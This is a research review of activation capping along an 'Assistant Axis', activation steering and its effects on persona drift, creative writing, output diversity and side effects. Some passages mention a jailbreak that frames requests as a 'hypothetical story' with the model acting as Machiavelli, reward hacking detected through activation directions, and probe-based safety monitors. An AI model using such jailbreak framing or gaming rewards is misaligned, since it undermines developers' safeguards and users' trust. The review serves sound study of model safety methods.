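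Like the drift measurements, the capping tests used simulated users and no frontier or reasoning models. Qwen 3 can reason before answering, but Lu and colleagues switched that feature off, and their documentation recommends that others do the same. The reward-hacking results show that a cap can work during extended reasoning, but they don't show that a cap on the Assistant Axis would.

Drift occurs in some Claude models as well as in small open models. Ding and colleagues used their comparison with meaningless filler to find when it began in four Claude models. From the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 lower in the coding session than with filler, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap was 0.64 by step 5 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.68 by step 25 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1 never reached a gap of 0.30, their threshold for drift, even after 1,500 steps. These measurements used only the models' answers,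 but testing a cap would require access to their activations, which only the developer has.

The method also assumes that one straight direction can represent the assistant character, an assumption Lu and colleagues consider likely to be flawed. Some of what makes up the assistant may have a more complicated shape in activation space, and some may exist only in the model's weights. If so, a model could behave unlike the assistant while staying above the threshold, where the cap does nothing. Lu and colleagues also expect that their list of roles missed some ways characters vary.

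In the ICML version of the paper, Lu and colleagues do not appear to have added tests that address these points. In its abstract, they repeat their January claim that capping stabilises models in conversations that cause drift and against persona-based jailbreaks.

### Use in released models

No laboratory appears to have announced that it uses activation capping in a released model. Lu and colleagues list putting it into production as an open challenge, alongside the alternative of steering during training. The public can use a research demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for studying the internals of language models. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) shows an ordinary and a capped Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with example conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, and each model's position on the axis. Developers can also download the published settings and cap Qwen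 or Llama themselves.

Laboratories do monitor activations with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations without changing them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research from January 2026, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes check each exchange or input and pass suspicious cases to a language model for closer review. The review calls probes a practical and deployed part of safety systems for frontier models. These systems screen for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and not for a model drifting out of character.

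An error by a probe does less harm than an error by a cap. If a probe flags a harmless request, the second model can clear it, and the user's answer is unaffected. A cap has no second check, so it alters the activation as soon as the projection is too low, and the altered activation affects the rest of the reply.

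## What capping may cost in fiction, role-play and personal voice

Activation capping keeps a model close to its default assistant character, which is rarely the character a novelist wants on the page. It might therefore make fiction, role-play and other writing in a distinctive voice plainer and more uniform. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The argument rests on four claims:

- Writing in a particular voice lies further from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis than ordinary help does (measured).
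- Pushing a model toward the assistant end makes its text plainer (measured, but with methods other than capping).
- A cap at the published settings changes the activations behind such writing (inferred).
- This change makes the writing flatter (inferred).

### Where distinctive voices lie on the axis

Lu and colleagues grouped the user messages from their simulated conversations by meaning and compared the projections of the replies. Replies to requests for a specific authorial voice had some of the lowest projections. For example, one user wanted a text to feel "rougher, more ironic" and to hint at spiritualism. Replies to editing requests had some of the highest projections. In one such request, a user complained that a draft had too many buzzwords but didn't ask the model to take on a voice.

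Poet was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant in both Gemma and Qwen, and in Llama the five least similar traits included irreverent and sarcastic.

Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's axis in 31 languages with features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature for vivid, lyrical language was among the ten closest to the non-assistant end in 24 languages, and a feature for explanatory, encyclopaedic phrasing was among the ten closest to the assistant end in 28. The comparison is noisy, since a feature for years and dates also appeared at the non-assistant end in every language. Still, together with the results on roles and requests, these findings make it likely that literary language lies toward the non-assistant end.

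### What happens when researchers push toward the assistant end

Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along axes computed from their finished versions. A base model only continues text, so they gave it openings such as "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 continuations of each at every steering strength. A language model categorised the first three traits in each self-description.

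Steering toward the assistant made both models mention agreeable traits, such as kind and helpful, more often. Llama also mentioned traits linked to openness, such as creative, curious and open-minded, less often. Gemma instead mentioned fewer outgoing traits and fewer anxious or impatient ones.

This is weak evidence about fiction. A model that less often calls itself creative may still write an inventive story, and openness fell in only one of the two models. That model is also an older version of Llama than the one Lu and colleagues capped.

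OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in GPT-4o that makes answers both safer and plainer when amplified. The feature is most active just before an assistant reply begins. GPT-5 described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when researchers steered toward the feature, and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when they steered against it. Amplifying the feature also reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in models that had become misaligned through training on bad advice.

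Danilov and colleagues provide the closest parallel to the feared flattening. They steered Gemma 3 4B as it wrote stories and played characters, and found 92 features across three layers that make text more vivid. Suppressing 11 of these removed poetic devices and brought back the assistant's manner or its commentary on the task. Two of the 11 were far more active in stories and role-play than in ordinary replies. Suppressing these two simplified the characters and often made the text open with an assistant's preamble. Danilov and colleagues describe the result as the assistant attempting to write a story.

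The experiment used strong settings to make the effects easy to see, and it tested each feature on only 12 prompts. Suppressing the other 81 features did not make the model return to writing as the assistant. Much of what makes this model's prose vivid may therefore be separate from whether it writes as the assistant.

None of these experiments used a cap. A cap never pushes an activation past the threshold τ, so results from strong steering may overstate a cap's effect on text whose activations are near τ. But when an activation is far below τ, a cap can change it more than a moderate steering vector would.

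### Whether a cap would act on creative writing

The models stayed within their usual assistant range in most of the simulated writing conversations, which is one reply to the argument. This is reassuring about ordinary writing help, but for several reasons, it does not show that a cap would leave such text unchanged.

Lu and colleagues averaged the projections over every token in a reply, then over all the conversations that reached the same turn. A cap checks each token separately, so it could alter a smuggler's dialogue in a story even if the story's average projection looks normal. When Meek and colleagues studied reward hacking, projections onto their cheating direction swung sharply just before the model cheated. An average can hide such a swing, so they investigated whether the peak would predict cheating better.

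The researchers also measured drift at an earlier layer than the ones they capped. A projection can fall within the assistant range and still be below the threshold, which is close to the default assistant's average.

One case study supports the claim that a cap would act on fiction. Qwen was playing a broker of inside information when a user asked about its background. The model had to invent a life story, and its projection fell. Other invented characters may have the same effect, but nobody has reported how often a cap would act while a model writes a novel chapter or a poem.

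### How much variation a cap removes along one direction

A simplified calculation shows what a cap could do if it acted often. Suppose the projections of some kind of text follow a normal distribution and τ equals the mean. The cap raises the lower half of the values to τ and leaves the upper half unchanged.

If we measure projections from the mean in standard deviations, a value Z becomes max(Z, 0) after capping. The average of its square is 1/2, because the upper half of the distribution contributes half of the original variance of 1. Its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean:

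variance after capping = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34.

The cap therefore leaves 34% of the original variance along this direction. The result depends strongly on where the text lies relative to τ.

| Mean projection of the text | Activations the cap changes | Variance left along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above τ | 16% | 75% |
| At τ | 50% | 34% |
| One standard deviation below τ | 84% | 7% |

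So a voice that lies mostly below the threshold would lose nearly all its variation along the axis. This illustration assumes a bell curve, which real projections may not follow.

It also does not mean that the text would lose 66% or 93% of its variety, because the axis is one direction among thousands and a cap leaves the others unchanged at the layer where it acts. In the earlier two-entry example, a cap at τ = 5 makes the characters more alike only in how far they are from the assistant. It moves the consultant from (4, 2) to (5, 2) and the angel from (1, 4) to (5, 4). The distance between them falls from 3.6 to 2, while the angel and the demon remain 4 apart.

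Later layers then process the capped activation, and software samples each token from the resulting probabilities. A small change in an activation can alter a whole story if it changes an early word, while a large change may have no visible effect. Some of the lost variance would come from differences between tokens in the same story, so losing it would not necessarily make separate stories more alike.

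*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) also concludes that a narrow range of behaviour need not coincide with a narrow range of activations. It matched the activations for each answer to the nearest role. Answers written by people were spread over the equivalent of 14.8 roles, and those from an instruction-tuned model over 31.7. The paper treats these measures as exploratory.

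### Whether the correction would flatten the text

Capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, so capping does not stop role-play altogether. But Lu and colleagues were checking whether its answers were harmful, not whether it played the broker convincingly. An information broker may also be easier to play near the assistant end than a ghost or a bard, because the job is largely answering questions.

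Scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, also held up. This is evidence against a general loss of sensitivity to feelings, but a model can score well on such a test and still write about grief in an impersonal style.

The original capping benchmarks left out fiction and output diversity, and no later study of capping appears to have tested either. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training affects fiction, notes that research on alignment's side effects rarely looks at creative writing.

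Capping would reduce some variation deliberately. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a role-playing persona's behaviour changed more in response to simulated user messages than the assistant's did, and people predicted the persona's behaviour less accurately. A developer of a medical chatbot would want to reduce that unpredictability, but a writer might be using the model because of it.

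### Thresholds in other languages

The best evidence that a cap would act on legitimate text comes from Yoo and colleagues' 31-language study, published in November 2026. They had Qwen answer ordinary questions in each language without a system prompt, so that it replied as itself. They then projected each language's average activation onto the English axis at each of the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, subtracted the English threshold, and averaged the eight differences.

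Only English was above the threshold, so the cap would raise the average activation in the other 30 languages even though the model was not playing a role. The shortfall tended to be largest in languages with the least text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's average projection and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive, was 0.831. It was still 0.813 when the researchers cut every response to 96 tokens, so differences in response length do not explain it.

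The correction's direction also suits these languages less well. At the middle layer, the average cosine similarity between a language's own axis and the English one was 0.846 for the languages with the most web text and 0.577 for those with the least. In Swahili, which had the lowest similarity, a correction of 1 unit along the English axis would move an activation only 0.38 units toward the Swahili assistant and 0.93 units at a right angle to that direction. The mismatch may be smaller in the later layers, where the cap acts, because the gap between the two groups narrows there.

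A low projection in Swahili may still indicate a real weakness. Yoo and colleagues found that the default state was closer to harmful role-play in languages with little web text, which fits earlier reports that jailbreaks succeed more often in those languages. A cap might therefore protect speakers of these languages as well as distort the replies they receive. The study did not generate capped text, so both effects are unknown. Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to calibrate the threshold separately for each language.

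Fiction in English could have a similar problem. Lu and colleagues calibrated on answers that include many characters but no novel chapters, poems or long scenes in dialect. If a change of language can shift a projection while the character stays the same, a change of genre might too, and a cap would then alter good fiction because it differs from the calibration data. This is an inference, but Meek and colleagues did have to choose new thresholds when they moved from programming tasks to ordinary questions.

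A threshold recalibrated for fiction, low enough to leave a villain's monologue alone, might also let through a jailbreak presented as fiction. The jailbreak Yoo and colleagues used begins by placing the model in a "hypothetical story", where it must act as Machiavelli.

### What users have said

In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of the research by Lu and colleagues, a user named Bolwin called the capped replies "sickening" and predicted that if Anthropic adopted the method, it would "kill their models' dominance in writing and roleplay". Another commenter hoped the method would become a legal requirement.

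These are opinions. The replies Lu and colleagues published come from conversations about AI consciousness, emotional distress and insider trading. Some readers dislike their tone, but the replies don't show how a capped model writes fiction. Bolwin's prediction was about Claude, which the researchers did not cap.

House of Solance's *Coherence, Not Conformity* (2026), written by people who build long-term AI companions, argues that a uniform cap treats a user spiralling into delusion the same as one who has spent months developing a character. It proposes looser thresholds for established users who show no signs of harm, and tighter ones for anyone who seems vulnerable.

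The published cap uses the same thresholds for everyone, but nobody has tested whether carefully built companions are less likely to drift into harm. A long relationship is not reassuring on its own, since the most serious case Lu and colleagues replayed involved a user who had become attached to the model.

Anyone can get a first impression by comparing an ordinary and a capped Llama side by side in Neuronpedia's free-chat mode. But one pair of stories is not enough to tell whether the differences come from the cap or from chance.

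### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give the same creative requests to Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with and without the published caps. The requests should include plain stories, passages in a specified voice and role-play as characters very unlike the assistant, with editing tasks for comparison. Each version of a model could write 16 responses to each of 100 requests. Researchers could then cut the responses to equal length before measuring their diversity.

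Two further versions would help explain any difference. One would steer constantly toward the assistant, at a strength that blocks as many jailbreaks as the cap does. This would show whether capping preserves more variety for the same gain in safety. The other would cap activations along a random direction, with corrections of similar size and frequency, to check whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect.

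Researchers already have suitable measures of variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* proposes a score that uses a base model to estimate how surprising each response is after the model has seen the others. *RISE-RL* (2026) has a language model compare two sets of six responses for differences in perspective, tone and imagery, ignoring similarities that follow from the request.

Quality needs a separate score. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) used the Creative Writing v3 benchmark to check a method for improving reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging fifteen writing skills. The models mostly kept their scores and sometimes improved. The test shows that such a check is practical for a method that changes a model's internal state.

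Lu and colleagues suggest having language models compare steered and unsteered responses in pairs. People should judge the pairs too, without knowing which response was steered, and rate how well each one achieves the requested voice. An LLM judge might favour the plainness that the experiment is meant to detect, since the one in the Olmo 3 experiment strongly favoured the less varied stories. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a clear preference.

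The software should also record how often the cap acts and by how much, to test the two inferred claims separately. If the cap rarely changes the activations behind distinctive writing, there is little reason to expect a loss. If it acts often but readers notice no difference and variety does not fall, the corrections are harmless. The argument for creative loss would be right if voice and variety declined most where the cap made its largest corrections, and a random cap did not have the same effect. Repeating the test at several thresholds, and measuring jailbreaks at each, would show how much expressive range a developer gives up for a given gain in safety.

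## A direct measurement: stronger steering, less varied responses

Deshpande and colleagues directly measured the variety of a model's outputs under ordinary steering, not capping. In most of their tests, responses became less varied as the steering strength λ increased. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) had already said that single fixed vectors confine outputs to narrow modes of behaviour, but as a general remark about the field.

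The study began as an attempt to address a shortage of training data for safety classifiers, which are models that detect toxic, false or flattering text. Well-trained assistants rarely write such text, so the researchers steered models into writing it. They measured variety because a classifier trained on distorted or repetitive examples may fail on real ones.

### How the experiment worked

Deshpande and colleagues studied four unwanted behaviours in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness (giving an answer that the supplied text does not support). For each behaviour they formed 128 pairs of examples, with one example in each pair displaying the behaviour and the other not. They put each example into a prompt asking whether the response displayed the behaviour, and recorded the activation at the last token.

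They then computed steering vectors in four ways. The first was the difference of means from contrastive activation addition (CAA), and the second was the same vector scaled to length one. The third came from logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the two kinds of example. The fourth used a recursive feature machine (RFM), which repeatedly fits a more flexible predictor and extracts the direction that most affects its predictions.

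The researchers asked the model for ordinary, well-behaved responses, so any bad behaviour had to come from the vector. They steered every layer at ten strengths, from λ = 0.1 to 1.0. At each setting, the model gave one response of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts. Most earlier studies had stopped before 128 tokens, so they could have missed problems that appear only in longer text. The full experiment produced 320 sets of 100 responses.

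Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each response displayed the behaviour. A separate model, ArmoRM, scored coherence on its own scale, so that a fluent answer would not lose marks for being false. The researchers measured diversity using MTLD within each response and the compression ratio across each set of responses.

Each response in a set answered a different prompt, so the set-level score reflects how similar a model's answers to different requests are. It does not measure how varied ten stories written for the same request would be.

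### What changed as λ increased

The researchers report how each measure correlates with λ, on a scale from −1 (a perfectly steady fall) to 1 (a perfectly steady rise). Success generally rose with λ and coherence fell, as in earlier work. Set-level diversity fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the 7B model, where diversity rose (0.73).

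Sample-level diversity also fell in seven of the eight combinations (all except toxicity on the 32B model), though it barely changed for toxicity and unfaithfulness. Responses mostly became shorter on the 7B model and longer on the 32B model.

Those figures are averages over the four kinds of vector. The separate results, some of which appear below, vary much more. Set-level diversity here is the inverse of the compression ratio, so a negative number means responses became less varied.

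| Model and behaviour | Vector | Success | Coherence | Sample-level diversity | Set-level diversity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hallucination | RFM | 0.14 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 7B, sycophancy | CAA | 0.20 | −0.43 | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| 32B, hallucination | CAA | 0.66 | −0.52 | −0.66 | −0.85 | 0.58 |
| 32B, hallucination | RFM | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.92 | 0.01 |
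| 32B, sycophancy | CAA | 0.48 | −0.73 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 0.30 |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering harms set-level diversity more than sample-level diversity. That may be true, but these correlations can't show it. A correlation measures how steady a change is, not how large, so a diversity score that fell by a total of 1% over ten equal steps would have a correlation of −1.

The two kinds of correlation also come from different amounts of data. A set of 100 responses has one compression ratio, so the set-level figures use ten points, one for each λ. The response-level figures use 1,000 individual responses, which vary for many reasons besides λ. Suppose the average MTLD falls by 1 at each step, from 90 to 81, while individual responses have a standard deviation of 20. That same decline would give a correlation of about −0.14 across the 1,000 responses but about −0.82 across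 the ten averages.

The smaller model did significantly better than the larger one in 8 of 16 comparisons on a combined score for success, coherence and sample-level diversity, and the larger model did significantly better in 2. Size may not be the only reason, since the same λ can steer one model more strongly than another, and the researchers tested only one family of models.

### Using the steered text to train classifiers

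For the practical test, the researchers replaced the examples of bad behaviour in a classifier's training data with steered responses from the 7B model and kept the good examples. They trained Mistral-7B on this data and tested it on real responses. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random bad response as more likely to be bad than a random good one. A classifier that guesses would score 0.5.

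For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the original examples and on responses to prompts that told the model to misbehave. Each behaviour had 28 steered runs, covering four kinds of vector at seven strengths.

| Behaviour | Original examples | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
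| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

For three of the four behaviours, at least one steered run beat prompting, but only 29 of all 112 runs did. Deshpande and colleagues count another 12 successes among 24 runs that steered a single layer, making 41 out of 136. (Their published AUROC scores show only 11 single-layer successes.) The comparison favours steering, because it compares the best of 28 steered runs with one prompted run. Response length may also have affected the results. The prompts for sycophancy and toxicity asked for two sentences at most, while steered responses could be much longer, and a classifier can learn to recognise length instead of bad behaviour.

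Stronger misbehaviour did not make better training data, so the researchers looked for a score that could identify useful settings without training a classifier for each one. They used the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any of the three is low. A setting with success and coherence of 0.9 but diversity of 0.1 has an average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The table shows how well each score correlated with AUROC.

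| Score used to choose a setting | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | −0.77 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| Coherence alone | 0.81 | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Success and coherence | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Success, coherence and n-gram diversity | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Adding diversity improved the combined score for every behaviour, though by very little for hallucination and sycophancy. With 28 runs, correlations below about 0.37 are hard to distinguish from zero. Coherence alone was a much better guide for three behaviours but badly misleading for sycophancy, so the main advantage of the three-part score is that it never correlated in the wrong direction. In the single-layer runs, which covered only unfaithfulness, similar scores reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, but those figures don't isolate diversity's contribution.

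### Coherence, repetition and length

Repetition within responses also lowers diversity scores for the whole set, so part of the drop may come from degenerate text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses n-gram diversity as one of its tests for such text.

The RFM vector for hallucination on the 32B model provides the best evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation. Set-level diversity fell steadily (−0.92), while sample-level diversity and length hardly changed. If individual responses had been looping, their MTLD should have fallen too. More likely, different responses began to share more phrases.

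It's still unclear from this case whether diversity falls before coherence does. The correlation for coherence was only −0.12, but as the MTLD example shows, a correlation that weak can occur even when the average declines steadily. With the CAA vector for sycophancy on the same model, coherence and both kinds of diversity fell clearly, so repetition probably explains part of the drop in diversity.

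A fixed λ affects some prompts more than others, so an average can also combine scores from sound and broken responses. To avoid this, the method in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) searches for a suitable strength for each input and rejects any output that ends in a loop. Deshpande and colleagues used one λ for all 100 prompts, so a few looping responses could have affected the score for a whole set.

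Ordinary checks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a detector that flags very short outputs, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character. When they amplified three features together in a small Qwen model, the detector flagged none of the model's answers to practical requests, such as a request for a soup recipe. Yet the share of distinct words had fallen to 35% of its usual value, and every response repeated phrases or used a very limited vocabulary.

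They also found that random directions, applied at a strength matched to one of their steered settings, reduced the share of distinct words to 65% of its usual value. Some loss of variety can therefore come from any large disturbance, whatever the vector represents. Deshpande and colleagues did not include random vectors, so we can't separate this general effect from the effects of particular behaviours in their results.

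But steering does not always make word choice less varied. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma 2 2B away from a feature linked to disclaimers about being an AI, the share of distinct words within responses stayed at 98% of normal, even though the proportion of responses written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%.

The effect of length is harder to rule out. Deshpande and colleagues cut the responses in each set to that set's median length. This only partly removes the bias against longer texts, because half the responses are already shorter and stay unchanged, and the cut-off appears to change with λ. If the median falls from 150 words at low strength to 100 at high strength, the high-strength responses are still shorter after truncation, so the bias still favors them.

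This length bias could explain part of the sycophancy exception, since two of the four vectors for that behaviour made the 7B model's responses clearly shorter. It could also exaggerate the fall in diversity on the 32B model, whose responses generally became longer. It can't explain the RFM result for hallucination, where length didn't change. Where the 7B model's responses became both shorter and less diverse, the bias would have hidden some of the fall in diversity.

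### Why a constant push could make responses alike

A simplified calculation shows how steering might produce this effect. Suppose a researcher adds λv just before the model chooses the next token, and ignore the rescaling that most models apply at that point. The new probability of each token is then proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(λ × ⟨v,u⟩),

where u is the vector the model uses to score that token. Tokens that align with v gain the same advantage on every prompt.

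Suppose a word has a 10% chance of being chosen on one prompt and a 50% chance on another. Let the only alternative be a word unaffected by v, and let ⟨v,u⟩ = 1. At λ = 3 the chances rise to 69% and 95%, and at λ = 6 they rise to 98% and nearly 100%, so the difference between the prompts almost disappears. Real steering usually acts at earlier layers, where its effects are more complicated. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a fuller theory of how λ changes next-token probabilities.

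The formula has the same form as the ideal result of reward training, with the token's alignment to v in place of the reward. Deshpande and colleagues note that post-training also reduces variety across responses while largely preserving it within each one. They suggest that a similar narrowing may explain both effects, but leave the question to future work. The similar formulas make the idea plausible but are weak evidence for it, because reward training, unlike steering, scores whole responses and changes the model's weights.

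A vector may also carry unrelated content into every response. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), adding an irrelevant topic to the training examples reduced the effectiveness of ordinary steering by 46%, compared with 12% for a method that filters out such content. Deshpande and colleagues matched their examples at random, so the two texts in a pair usually answered different prompts. Averaging over 128 pairs removes much of the resulting noise, but any topic or style that remained in the vector would have been the same for all 100 responses in a set.

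### Vectors that increase variety

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, found that steering often made outputs more varied. They generated short labelled texts in 11 languages with four Gemma and Llama models. They steered with two kinds of vector, one pointing toward the target language and one, meant to improve quality, pointing from machine-translated text toward text written by people.

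Without examples in the prompt, both kinds of steering usually raised diversity, especially in the smaller models and at early layers. Gemma 2 27B was the main exception. With examples in the prompt, the average distance in meaning between texts rose in 16 of 24 combinations of model, vector and layer. It fell by 3% to 6% in all six combinations for Gemma 2 27B. The largest drop, 45%, was in one combination for Llama 3.1 8B.

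Some of the increases may reflect damage, because text that wanders off the task can look diverse. Steering Llama 3.1 70B toward the target language at an early layer raised distance in meaning by 44% but reduced variety of wording by 30%. An LLM judge's scores for fluency and for using the right language and label also fell by about 10%. The quality vectors changed the judge's scores only slightly, so damage is a less likely explanation for their gains.

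Cegin and colleagues averaged diversity over several strengths, so their results don't show how it changes with λ. They do show that adding a vector doesn't always reduce variety. The vector's purpose also matters. Schapiro and colleagues found that a vector built to promote creativity made a model less likely to repeat its most common answers.

Even steering meant to reduce repetition can be too strong. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it token by token. Mild steering reduced repetition and did little harm. Stronger steering could lower the quality of the samples as a group even while individual samples improved, and at the highest strengths repetition returned.

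### Steering toward good behaviour

The OLMo experiment tested only vectors that pushed toward bad behaviour. The calculation above applies to any constant push, so steering toward honesty or kindness could narrow responses in the same way, though perhaps by a different amount. An assistant already tends to behave well, so a developer might need only a small λ, or might be pushing the model further into a range that post-training had already narrowed.

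The closest evidence comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, then steered it toward compassion in 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. Constant steering restored compassion, but the share of repeated four-word runs within a response rose from about 4% to 18% over the conversation. In separate single-turn tests, strong steering also lengthened the average response from about 360 tokens to 1,000. When they steered toward honesty instead, repetition within responses stayed below 5%, but the model still repeated more from earlier turns under constant steering than under the other methods.

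Those other methods steer only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary, as in the honesty tests described earlier. One moves them all to the same target projection. The other reflects them across the boundary, moving those further from it by more. At the setting used for compassion, with the boundary at 0, reflection changes projections of −1 and −2 to 5 and 10. Reflection caused the least repetition and constant steering the most, with the shared target in between.

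An activation cap resembles the shared-target method because it also moves every low projection to a single value, so it might cause some repetition, but less than constant steering. However, Herbster and colleagues set their target far beyond the boundary, while a cap stops at its threshold and so makes smaller corrections. They also measured repetition within conversations, not whether separate conversations became more alike.

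## Steering one behaviour and measuring 66 others

Steering can have side effects besides loss of diversity. A vector meant to make a model more thorough might also make it more cautious, less funny or less likely to refuse, and most studies check only a few of these qualities. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three small models toward one behaviour at a time and scored every response for 67 behaviours. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides the one it targeted. The similarity between two vectors predicted these effects poorly.

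### The experiment

The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. For each one, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They computed a difference-of-means vector, scaled it to length one, and added it at one middle layer for every token of the prompt and response:

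new activation = h + λ × n × v,

where n is the average length of an activation at that layer. At λ = 0.02, the added vector is therefore 2% as long as a typical activation.

A side effect can show up only if the prompt leaves room for it. For example, a model is unlikely to calm anyone down while fixing a sorting function. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts, 16 of each of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests that might or might not be harmful. One of the creative writing prompts was to write a scene in which an astronaut finds an unexpected object floating in the cabin.

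For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of λ, from negative to positive, in which every sampled response passed a check for garbled or repetitive text. The limits were between ±0.008 and ±0.1 for the Gemma models and between ±0.3 and ±0.8 for Qwen, another sign that a value of λ has little meaning outside its own model. They then sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, which gave about 128,000 responses per model across the 67 vectors.

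An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored the responses, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. A second judge from a different family, Qwen-3.6-27B, re-scored a subset, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. But when one of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours, including empathy and the use of analogies. The judges therefore apply the definitions consistently, but their scores may not match readers' views of what is original or punchy.

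### How to read one entry in the results

The results form a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each entry, the researchers fit a straight line to each prompt's scores at different values of λ, then average the slopes across prompts.

Suppose a vector for thoroughness is applied at five strengths (λ) ranging from −0.02 to 0.02, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 points per unit of λ. Because each vector has its own range, Ong and colleagues multiply the slope by the width of the range. Here the width is 0.04, so they would report a change of 0.4 points.

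This figure is the change from the strongest steering away from thoroughness to the strongest steering toward it. A developer who starts from the unsteered model and steers in only one direction would see about half that change.

### How common the side effects were

Some vectors did not reliably change even the behaviour they were meant to change, so the researchers did not count them as working. The table gives results for the rest.

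| Model | Working vectors | Possible side effects that were significant | Median change | Top tenth of changes exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions reduced variety of wording, probably because they steered more strongly. Ong and colleagues' result suggests that weak steering in a random direction has little effect, and that these side effects come from what the vectors contain.

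The changes also occurred in fluent text. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* (2024) recommended checking steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity. Those checks help find damage, but every vector's range in this experiment was supposed to keep perplexity within 20% of normal, so a perplexity check would have missed most of these side effects.

These are some of the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B.

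| Steered toward | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) | +1.09 |
| Driving toward a solution for a customer | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what the user asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defences to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

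Some of these effects are unsurprising, since a minimal answer has little room for examples. But few people would expect a vector for secure code to make a model add unrequested suggestions in general.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. Each vector has a score for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each measured behaviour has a score for how strongly it responds to elaboration. The predicted effect of a vector on a behaviour is the product of their scores. Vectors at the high end of the elaboration scale increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce punchy or minimal answers, while vectors at the low end do the reverse.

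Longer responses are part of this pattern, because the vectors that increased elaboration most also tended to lengthen responses most. But the judge's scores did not simply reflect length, because the pattern explained slightly more of the variance after the researchers adjusted the scores for response length. The pattern was also much weaker in ordinary text, where the leading pattern explained only about 9% to 10% of the variance in scores.

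Roughly half of the significant effects were mostly due to something other than the pattern, and the pattern explained safety side effects less well in the Gemma models than in Qwen. A developer who has tested a vector's effect on refusals in one model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect in another.

### Creative writing

Ong and colleagues averaged all six kinds of prompt together, so they report no separate results for creative writing. Their checks suggest that splitting the results by kind of prompt would not have helped much. After they subtracted each effect's overall average, the remaining differences between kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the Gemma-3-4B data, so most of the apparent difference between, say, stories and coding answers could have been noise.

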